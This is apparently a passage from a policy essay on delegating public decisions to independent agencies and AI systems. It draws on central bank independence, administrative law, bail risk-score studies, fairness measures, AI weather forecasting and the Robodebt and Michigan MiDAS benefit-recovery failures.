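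Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, objected in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that real central bankers do not try to push output above what the economy can sustain. In the model's terms, their k is zero, and so is the bias. This is a fair criticism of the model as a description of central bankers, but a politician facing an election may well have a positive k, which is a reason to leave the decision to someone who doesn't. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no visible loss of growth. This correlation is reasonably favourable evidence for independence, but countries whose voters and banks particularly dislike inflation may be the ones that choose an independent central bank.

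### When ability does matter

Alesina and Guido Tabellini (2007) give ability a larger role in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* In their model, results depend on a policymaker's ability and effort, and nobody knows the ability in advance. Politicians want to be re-elected, so they need results good enough to satisfy the voters. Bureaucrats want their professional peers to think them talented, so any improvement in results helps them. If ability varies widely, it mostly determines whether a politician satisfies the voters, and a little extra effort is unlikely to change the outcome. This weakens the politician's incentive to work hard but not the bureaucrat's.

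Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats are preferable to politicians for technical tasks where ability matters more than effort and it is very uncertain who has that ability. In related work, they add that politicians do better when the public's preferences may change or when a policy requires compensating the losers. Their argument about career incentives gives no direct reason to choose an AI system, which has no career. It might apply to the company that supplies the system, if the company's future sales depended on how well the system made decisions and not on how well it performed in demonstrations.

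Before giving an AI system any power, a government can test it on thousands of old cases, which it can't do with a newly appointed official. This works better for benefit claims than for interest rates. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled policy meetings a year, the effects of each decision take many months to appear, and nobody can observe what a different rate would have done. A central bank therefore needs decades to build a track record that is good evidence of its skill, although the commitment argument for its independence does not require one.

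The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argues in *Regulating Europe* (1996) that independent experts may pursue efficiency, where a good policy can leave everyone better off, but that decisions that take from one group to give to another need the approval of a majority. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU* (2006) that most policies do some of both. A rise in interest rates, for example, helps savers at the expense of borrowers.

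Majone's limit on delegation is more useful when applied to each choice within a task. Parliament redistributes income when it sets the earnings limit for a benefit, and a system that adds up a claimant's earnings only applies that choice. But the agency must also decide how many people it will wrongly refuse to avoid overpaying others. This can look like a technical software setting, although it determines who is harmed by mistakes.

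### Tucker's conditions, applied to one task

*Unelected Power* (2018), by Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out the fullest list of conditions under which a legislature may delegate a task to an agency insulated from day-to-day politics. The table applies these conditions to an AI system whose only task is to decide whether a claimant's earnings over the past three months are below a statutory limit.

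| Tucker's condition | The earnings system |
|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal. | It can if the statute lists which income counts. A phrase like "reasonable expenses" leaves part of the goal to the system. |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost. | People disagree about where the limit should be, but hardly anyone wants the agency to add up earnings wrongly. |
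| The government has trouble committing itself to the goal. | Usually it doesn't. A government short of money might still be tempted to tighten the checks without announcing it. |
| The tools can be expected to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them. | The agency needs tests on cases with reliable answers, and outside auditors need access to the system and its mistakes. |
| The agency makes no big choices about distribution or values. | Counting income involves none. The balance between wrongful refusals and overpayments does, so elected politicians should set it. |
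| The legislature is able to oversee the work. | A committee can do this if it receives error rates and can question the official in charge. |
| Public esteem can motivate those who decide. | Esteem gives the system no motive. The agency's managers may care about their own reputations. |

The system does well on Tucker's first condition and badly on the third and seventh. Failing the third is less serious than it looks, because Tucker's conditions are for insulating an agency from politicians, which is a much bigger step than giving it work. If there is no commitment problem, there is little reason to put the system beyond a minister's reach, but the agency can still use it under ordinary political control, as it uses its own staff. Failing the seventh is harder to fix, because Tucker relies partly on officials who want to be respected for keeping to their mandate. A legislature that replaces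 them with software needs another source of that pressure.

Tucker also says that a law delegating power to an agency should state the agency's purposes and powers, who makes its decisions, and by what procedure. The agency should publish the principles it will follow where it has discretion, and give the legislature enough information to judge both the agency's work and the arrangement itself. The law should also settle in advance what happens in an emergency that the mandate does not cover. For the earnings system, this could be a sudden recession in which three-month-old payslips are a poor guide to people's current income. Officials would need the power to suspend the system and a way to recognize when they should.

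### How the law controls agents who know more

Legislatures and courts have long overseen agencies whose work they only partly understand. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces this kind of oversight in the United States to railway regulation. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 because judges and legislators could not work out what a reasonable freight rate was. The commission began setting rates, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that Congress had not explicitly given it that power. Congress then granted the power in laws passed in 1906 and 1910. In 1913 the court held that judges should not second-guess the commission's economic conclusions but could check whether it had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure.

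Caputo calls the underlying difficulty the "capability-accountability trap", much like the dilemma between competence and control that Wuttke and colleagues describe. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted being caught in it as the court deliberated on a technical dispute about emissions: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) applies this experience to AI. It mainly addresses decisions about how to govern AI itself, but the legal doctrines it draws on are general.

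Under American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must speak especially clearly if it wants the agency to settle a major question. Caputo would limit delegations to AI in a similar way. An AI system might research and propose the level of risk at which a developer has to run comprehensive safety tests, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. The same reasoning would let a system allocate a company's safety testers among risks, with human approval for large shifts. The intelligible principle requirement is weaker in practice than it sounds, because the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for violating it since 1935 and declined to revive the doctrine in 2025. A legislature that wants to control an AI system should therefore give it much more precise instructions than American courts require Congress to give an agency.

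Other doctrines govern how an agency decides. It must give its actual reasons, not a justification its lawyers thought of later. It must also consider the whole record of evidence and, when it makes a rule, invite public comments and respond to them. A court can check all of this without knowing whether the decision is right. Since 2024, American courts have also stopped deferring to agencies on what an ambiguous statute means. An AI system's reading of an ambiguous benefits law should get no special weight either, however often the system has counted earnings correctly.

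Caputo adds that relying on someone else's competence is not always a mistake. Congress would have to turn itself into hundreds of specialist offices to do the agencies' work, and would then barely function as a legislature. Estlund's objection to experts as bosses does not apply here, because an agency's authority comes from the statute.

### Where the comparison with agencies fails

Caputo acknowledges that administrative law does not fit many of the problems AI raises. The requirement to give reasons is probably the clearest example. Writing out reasons takes an official some effort, which can expose a weak argument before anyone is harmed. A language model can write equally fluent reasons for refusing a claim or granting it, so the text alone is poor evidence of why it decided. Caputo hopes that research on interpreting models' internal workings and monitoring their written reasoning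 could eventually give a better guarantee than human officials offer.

For simple decisions, a partial test of the stated reason works better on software than on people. Suppose a system refuses a driver and gives as the reason that his March earnings were too high. The agency can run the same file again with lower March earnings, and if the system still refuses, the stated reason was not the whole explanation. The test works less well on an official, who can't forget the case and decide it afresh. It is also much harder to use when a ruling depends on many facts together, or on a judgment that no single change would reverse.

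An agency's expertise also changes slowly, as staff come and go, whereas a supplier can replace a model overnight. The old model's track record may then be little evidence of how the new one will perform. The 2026 article proposes two rules that would help. A "Model and System Dossier" would add each AI system's purpose, test results, monitoring and version history to the official record. A "material-model-change trigger" would specify when an update amounts to changing the rule the system applies, in which case the agency would have to go through a new public procedure.

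The third proposal, "deference to audit", is more debatable. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than because it is expert. Caputo argues that one audit can cover many decisions, which could reduce the burden of procedure. The American government took three years and had to process 700,000 comments to revise a single number in its air-quality standards. But a judge who can't assess a model may not be able to assess an audit of it either. The proposal's value depends on how good the standards are and how independent the auditors are. A court can't learn much from an overall error rate about whether the agency treated a particular claimant lawfully, so audits would have to supplement individual appeals, not replace them.

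All of these controls depend on people who can suffer consequences. A court can send a bad decision back to an agency, whose head then has to explain it to Congress. Caputo wants government to be "scrutable" in two ways, so that people can understand a decision and can also identify who is responsible for it. AI might well help people understand decisions by letting judges and citizens search enormous records easily. But it could make it harder to identify who is responsible if the agency blames the supplier and the supplier says the agency chose the settings.

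### How easily the power can be taken back

The commitment argument conflicts with making every delegation easy to reverse. If a president could dismiss central bankers for refusing to cut rates, people would expect cuts before elections, and most of the benefit of delegating would disappear. American law deals with this by making the power hard for a president to take back but fairly easy for Congress. In 2026 the Supreme Court had to decide how strongly the law protects that power from the president.

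On June 29, the Supreme Court decided two cases about dismissals. In one, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), it held that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, an expert agency that polices competition and consumer fraud, from dismissal without cause. The 6–3 decision overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). As Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) explains, Congress had created many other agencies on the assumption that the precedent would protect them too.

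The Federal Reserve fared better. President Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in August 2025 over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the bank. In *Trump v. Cook* the Supreme Court left her in office while her lawsuit continues. The majority held that the governors' protection from dismissal is consistent with the Constitution, that courts can review a dismissal, and that "cause" has to meet a substantial threshold. Roberts reasoned that a president could otherwise use any alleged misstep as a pretext for dismissal, and that governors would know this when they voted.

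The protection is fairly fragile. The court ruled 5–4 on the narrow ground that Cook had not received proper notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the allegations would be sufficient cause. In a footnote, the court allowed the president to try again with a fairer procedure, and the White House has since set up a three-member committee to consider the charges, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). All three members are people Trump chose for senior posts. Cook has declined to attend a hearing planned for December, and her lawyer calls the committee a façade for a decision already made. How much executive power the Federal Reserve can exercise while its governors have this protection is also unsettled, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

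So far the bank has continued to act independently. Trump said in July that he wanted a rate cut but would defer to the bank's new chair, Kevin Warsh (Halaschak, 2026, *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike*). In September the bank raised rates for the first time in more than three years (CBS News, *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation*). One increase is limited evidence of independence, because nobody outside the bank can tell whether it would have been larger or earlier without the pressure.

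Congress could end the arrangement much more simply. The Supreme Court noted that Congress could let presidents dismiss governors at will, and earlier governments went further. Congress let the first national bank's charter expire in 1811 and created a second bank five years later. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the second bank's renewal in 1832, and the country went without a central bank for about 80 years. Roberts blames the financial panics of that period largely on Jackson's campaign. Whether or not that is fair to Jackson, the episode shows that withdrawing a delegation can be legally easy but very damaging.

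In Britain, under the Bank of England Act 1998, the government sets the inflation target and the bank chooses the interest rate to meet it. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can temporarily take over the decision by giving the bank instructions, but it must do so publicly, and the instructions lapse unless Parliament approves them.

A similar arrangement would suit an AI system that checks earnings, although it needs much less protection from politicians than a central bank does. No one's wages depend on whether people expect the system to stay, so the agency should be able to switch it off the same day it finds a serious fault. But a minister who wanted to save money before a budget could tell the agency to make the system treat incomplete documents more strictly, and thousands of people might lose their benefits without any change in the law. Requiring the agency to publish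 such changes in advance would make this harder to do, and the agency could still remove the system just as easily.

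## Bail decisions and risk-scoring algorithms

American judges decide millions of times a year whether someone who has just been arrested should wait for trial at home or in jail, so their track record grows much faster than that of a central bank, which makes only a few interest-rate decisions a year. Most bail decisions depend on a prediction, and within months a court can see whether the people it released came back and whether they were arrested again. Bail therefore seems like an ideal test of whether an algorithm can decide better than officials, but years of research have produced conflicting results, partly because nobody can observe what the people in jail would have done if a judge had released them.

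### The decision and the score

At a first hearing, a judge can release a defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or require money as security. In some places the judge can also order detention outright. The defendant has not been convicted, so the decision should not be a punishment, and the law limits what the judge may consider. New York judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court. In the large mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, judges also weigh the risk of a new arrest. They may not consider anything unrelated to these two risks, such as a refusal to admit guilt.

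A risk score estimates the same risks from the defendant's file. To build one, developers take past cases in which a court released the defendant, find which facts correlated with missed hearings or new arrests, and assign points to each fact. The city's score counts facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges. It produces one total from 0 to 73 for missing court and another from 0 to 30 for a new arrest, and the software groups each total into six levels. Defendants at level 6 for a new arrest are recommended for detention, and everyone else is recommended for release, often with check-ins.

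Courts in many parts of the United States use the Public Safety Assessment to score defendants' risk. The scores rely on criminal history and age and leave out race and gender, as Harvard's Access to Justice Lab explains. A separate formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, based partly on how much risk the county will tolerate. A county can therefore make the recommendation for a given score more lenient or harsher without changing the predictions.

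### A simulation with New York's records

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) made bail a leading example of what algorithms might do for government. The researchers studied about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had decided whether to release the defendant. The judges released almost three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15 percent of those released missed court. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on some of the cases and tested it on others. The model combined many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and used the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

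The researchers then simulated a policy of full automation, in which the model ranked defendants by predicted risk and the court released the lowest-risk defendants first. When the court released as many people as the judges had, missed court appearances, which the paper calls "crime", fell by up to 24.7 percent. When it kept missed appearances at the judges' level, it could jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people. New York law tells judges to consider the risk of missing court, but the simulated policy also reduced new arrests, including those for violent crime. The researchers found that a court could get these gains while reducing racial disparities in who goes to jail.

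The gains were possible because the judges ranked some defendants very differently from the model. They released nearly half of the people the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released missed court.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The simulation had to account for selective labels, the problem that outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way. A jailed defendant cannot choose to miss a hearing, so the court cannot tell from its records whether he would have appeared if released. This matters most when judges know something that is missing from the file. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, but the judge notices in court that some of them seem confused about where they are or have nobody to stay with, and jails most of that group.

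| | Defendants | Would miss court if free | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 800 | 80 | 80 missed court (10%) |
| Judge jails | 200 | 80 | Nothing |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 10%, though the true rate is 16% |

An algorithm trained on these records would predict a 10 percent risk for everyone. It would predict 20 missed hearings if the 200 people in jail were released, when the actual number would be 80. The judge's decisions would therefore look needlessly harsh, even though they were based on something useful the judge had noticed.

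Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. New York assigns cases to whichever judge is on duty, so judges working similar shifts see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and have the algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail, leaving 80, as many as the strict judge released. If 8 of the algorithm's 80 missed court and 12 of the strict judge's 80 did, the algorithm was better at choosing the extra ten to jail. In the actual data, the algorithm needed to jail only about half as many extra people as the stricter judges did to prevent the same number of missed hearings.

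This comparison tests only the choice of whom to jail beyond those whom lenient judges already jail. The 24.7 and 41.9 percent figures also depend on releasing people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar files. When they assumed instead that these people were considerably riskier than they looked, the gains shrank but did not disappear. So the evidence that judges often choose the wrong people to jail is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of the gain. Courthouse News reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

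### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tried the Public Safety Assessment in real hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Commissioners, the judicial officers who run first hearings there, received its score and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. They could ignore both. Their main choice was between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, and cash bail.

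*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from interim data covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases. The table shows how often the decisions matched the score's recommendation.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Score harsher than the commissioner | 20.7% | 17.1% |
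| Commissioner harsher than the score | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by less than six percentage points. The researchers used the random assignment to test whether this improved the decisions despite the problem of selective labels. If each half of the trial had 1,000 defendants, for example, about the same number in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, although nobody knows what that number is. If 560 defendants in the half without the score get signature bonds and stay out of trouble, and 550 do in the half with it, the score must have led to about ten more unnecessary bail orders. The court can count both groups from its own records.

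In the trial, showing the score made no measurable difference to the error rate. The researchers also searched for the best rule for when to show it. The rule they found would have shown the score only for a small group of defendants with many risk factors, and it would have cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

It was harder to estimate how the score would do without a commissioner, because no defendants had their bail set that way. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range, using the best and worst possibilities for the missing outcomes. Even so, they found that using the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did, especially for non-white defendants. They found no reliable difference in how many released defendants would have been arrested again.

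Which system is better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. The researchers add them up as

R = m + ℓu

where m is the share of all cases in which someone gets a signature bond and then a new arrest, u is the share with unnecessary cash bail, and ℓ is how bad the unnecessary bail is by comparison. The data favour the commissioners when ℓ is at least 1.78. Below that they cannot tell which is better, and at no value do they favour the score. So the trial does not show that commissioners made fewer errors in total if both kinds count equally. It does show that the score was harsher with no visible benefit.

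Wisconsin law at the time allowed cash bail only to make sure that defendants returned to court, so missed hearings are arguably a better test than new arrests. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar threshold for missed hearings, 1.63. The threshold for violent arrests was only 0.35. About 5 percent of defendants were arrested for a violent crime, so most of the extra people a harsher system makes pay bail would not have been arrested for one.

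The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, to decide the cases from the facts used for the score. It too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the commissioners did. This result is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, but even an excellent model could infer only a limited amount from a dozen facts on a form.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results for the whole trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. When the score was available, 28 percent of defendants had a new arrest, compared with 27 percent when it was not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. The researchers' best guess is that the score separated risky defendants from safe ones poorly, and that bail deterred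 hardly anyone. They estimate that the commissioner's choice could change the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants.

In December 2019, four years before the final report on these results, the county announced that it would start printing the score for all eligible defendants in custody the next month, according to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

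### Judges who overrule the score

Even a good risk score will do little if judges often ignore its advice. Angelova and colleagues measured how often this happened in a mid-Atlantic city, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge who preferred to release more people would not look unskilled. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, then extended the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants.

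On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90 percent of judges did worse than it and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. In a survey, the judges who did better than the algorithm attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether defendants could afford bail, while the less skilled judges attached more importance to demographic facts such as race. Less skilled judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

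A court that wanted to let only its skilled judges override the score could not reliably identify them from the estimates for individual judges. Those estimates are too imprecise, though the estimate of how many judges are skilled is fairly good. Seniority would not identify them either, because the skilled judges had about as much experience as the others. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that is a poor basis for deciding who may override the score.

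Recommendations can also change decisions without improving anyone's predictions. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. One explanation is that judges expect less blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed official advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, while misconduct changed little. Both findings suggest that recommendations can shift blame as well as provide information.

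### Why the results differ

These studies compare different things, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Kleinberg and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested whether the algorithm ranked defendants better. The Dane County study took the score's recommendations as they were. In cases where commissioners could not see the score, it recommended cash bail 36.5 percent of the time, while the commissioners imposed it 25.2 percent of the time. A harsher system will usually impose more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people somewhat better. Lowering the score's rate of cash bail recommendations to match the commissioners' rate would have been a fairer test of its predictions, and the county could have done this without rebuilding the score.

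Harshness is probably not the whole explanation, since defendants with high scores in Dane County missed court only slightly more often than those with low scores. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its score on its own defendants. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Public Safety Assessment was developed on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and that violent reoffending in some places that use it is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The simplicity of the score seems to matter less, since the city's points system predicted misconduct almost as well as the kind of model used in the New York study.

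The human baselines differed too. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, almost always without a prosecutor. They had little chance to learn anything useful that the algorithm lacked. In Dane County, prosecution and defence lawyers took part in the hearing, so a commissioner might have learned much more from it. If so, an algorithm's advantage over hurried judges would be weak evidence of how it would compare with the same judges given twenty minutes for each case.

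The New York study simulated full automation, while the Dane County trial tested the score as an aid to judges. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decision-making, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Albright's larger effect is compatible with that conclusion because it concerns only borderline cases. The estimated gains are largest when judges have the least say, but no court has tested that arrangement in a trial.

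### Two standards of fairness that conflict

Even a system that clearly predicted better than judges could be unfair by a reasonable standard. Suppose two groups of 1,000 defendants differ in how many would be rearrested if released, and a score flags some people in each group as high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a new arrest | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged as high risk | 500 | 200 |
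| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| Correct flags as a share of all flags | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless defendants flagged | 40% | 10% |

By one standard the score treats the groups equally, because a flag means a 60 percent chance of a new arrest in both. By another it does not, because a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in group B. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) why this happens. The share of harmless people flagged is

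f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s

where p is the share of the group who would have a new arrest, v is the share of flags that are correct, and s is the share of future arrests that the score catches. In the example v and s are both 0.6 for each group. Since p is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, f has to differ. Only perfect prediction or equal base rates would allow all of these measures to match.

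The court could raise the risk score needed to flag someone in group A until it wrongly flagged only 50 people, or 10 percent of the harmless people in that group. It might then flag 170 people, 120 of them correctly. Flagged people in group A would then have a 71 percent chance of a new arrest, compared with 60 percent in group B. The court would also release 180 more people from group A who are later arrested again, and some of their victims would probably also belong to group A.

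In 2016 there was a dispute over whether COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida, treated Black and white defendants equally. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, but only about 23 percent of white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups, and both claims were broadly right.

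The conflict is mathematical and applies equally to judges, though few courts measure it for them. An algorithm can still reduce racial disparities compared with current practice, as the New York simulation suggests. But when each of two systems does better on a different standard, measuring their accuracy more precisely will not show which to choose. A legislature has to decide which errors matter more and for whom. The base rates also come from arrests, so if the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look riskier than people elsewhere who behave the same way.

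### Objections to predicting at all

Wang and colleagues argue that governments should stop presuming that it is acceptable to use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and make a decision based on that prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 systems that do this. They examined eight closely, including COMPAS, and identified seven flaws that they think better engineering cannot easily fix. They would treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids these flaws.

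One of their objections is that a good prediction can still lead to a bad decision. Bail may not change a defendant's behaviour, and a high bail amount may even make later offending more likely. The Dane County results strongly support this. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that designers of automated decision systems treat policy changes as prediction problems. A court that wants fewer missed hearings could also remind people to come, which doesn't require predicting who would forget. In New York City, redesigned summons forms and text-message reminders cut missed court dates for minor offences by 13 to 21 percent, according to *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020).

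Wang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can predict social outcomes accurately. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose developer reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a system ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before an independent study found an AUC of 0.63. This is a good reason to distrust developers' own figures, but a weaker reason to leave bail decisions to judges, who have to make the same kind of prediction and, in the mid-Atlantic city, mostly predicted less accurately than a simple score.

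A more serious problem is that defendants can't easily contest a risk score. A defendant can show that the file lists a conviction that isn't his, but he can't show from jail that he would have come to court. This is the selective labels problem again, and it leaves both defendants and researchers without evidence. A judge's hunch is just as hard to disprove, but the defendant's lawyer can at least offer the judge a new fact, such as a job that starts on Monday. An appeal also can't give back days already spent in jail. Wang and colleagues add that a proper appeals process uses up the savings that make automation attractive, though this matters less for bail, where most of the hoped-for benefit comes from jailing fewer people.

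There is little reason to worry here that people will game the system, since the main way to lower a score based on criminal history is to avoid getting arrested. The burden of proof is harder to assess. Applying it only to algorithms protects judges whose decisions nobody has checked. Still, courts have some reason to hold an algorithm to a higher standard, because one score repeats the same mistake in every courtroom that uses it, while 62 judges make different mistakes. A developer should have to show an improvement on local cases before a court adopts a score, and the court should have to publish the same figures for its judges.

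### Weather forecasts and a complete record

Unlike courts, weather services can check all their predictions, because a forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. A common measure for rain forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, and a lower average over thousands of forecasts is better. A new system can forecast the same days as the old one, so the old system's average score is an exact baseline.

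The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental service, put an AI model into regular operation in February 2025. It reported that the model beat its physics-based one by up to 20 percent on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. When the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration introduced its own AI model in December 2025, it reported better cyclone tracks at longer range but worse forecasts of intensity, so forecasters can use the AI model for a storm's path and another model for its intensity. The European centre also kept its physics-based model running so that it could switch back at once if the AI model began to fail.

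Even AI weather forecasting has a limited track record on rare events. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) found that leading AI models did worse than the European physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. A high average score would have hidden this weakness, even though the most lives may depend on these forecasts.

Courts could collect some of the missing data themselves. In minor cases that a judge thinks could reasonably go either way, the court could release a random share of defendants and track what happens. This would expose the public to some extra risk and provide evidence only about borderline cases, but a better prediction is most likely to change the decision in those cases. The court would still have to use arrests as a measure of crime, because it cannot observe crime directly.

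## Automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

Australia and the American state of Michigan both automated the recovery of overpaid benefits in the 2010s, and both wrongly pursued tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The task seems suited to automation because whether someone was overpaid last year depends mostly on past earnings, which payslips can confirm. That makes it easier to check than whether a judge was right to jail a defendant. Both governments took the same shortcut of assuming that people had earned their income evenly over time.

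### A year's income divided by 26

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefit overpayments. The judge who approved the latest compensation for its victims, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, describes how it worked:

1. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, obtained a person's income from the tax office.
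2. It divided that income evenly across the fortnights in the period.
3. It compared the result with the earnings the person had reported while on benefits.
4. If the figures differed, it required the person to explain why.
5. If the person did not supply enough information, it decided that he owed a debt. It could then take the money from his future benefits, tax refund or bank account.

Suppose a fruit picker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. For the other half he has no work, truthfully reports no earnings and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 in a fortnight.

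| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights picking fruit | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | None claimed |
| 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 |

Averaging makes it look as if he was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights when he had no work, so he gets a bill for A$5,850 that he doesn't owe.

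Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the public inquiry into the scheme, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially badly affected because the academic year straddles two tax years.

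Australian law already required the department to assess what a person actually earned or received in each fortnight, but the software applied a different rule. The law's precision therefore did not protect anyone, even though checking earnings against a precise legal rule seems like the kind of narrow task that is safest to delegate.

### Warnings that changed nothing

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of them had been overpaid. Beach describes one group whose debts, when the department recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amounts it had recovered. But the department could not lawfully demand money from anyone on the basis of averaged income alone.

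Its officials had good reason to know this before they started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, the cabinet proposal stated that no new legislation was needed and, falsely, that the method of assessing income would not change. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

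Beach takes this history from the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that reported in 2023. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison has rejected the criticism. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme in early 2017, by which time its unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent.

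The Australian scheme continued for almost three more years. In November 2019 the Federal Court held that the basis for raising such debts was irrational and therefore unlawful, according to *Technology and Public Law*, a book chapter on automation in government.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a $47 million computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. *Technology and Public Law* reports that the state laid off agency staff to save money and that MiDAS treated any inconsistency in the data as evidence of illegal conduct. The agency accused more than 40,000 people of fraud before it stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

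The penalty was 400 percent of the alleged overpayment, plus interest. For an alleged overpayment of $1,000, the state could demand $5,000 in repayment and penalties, before interest, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

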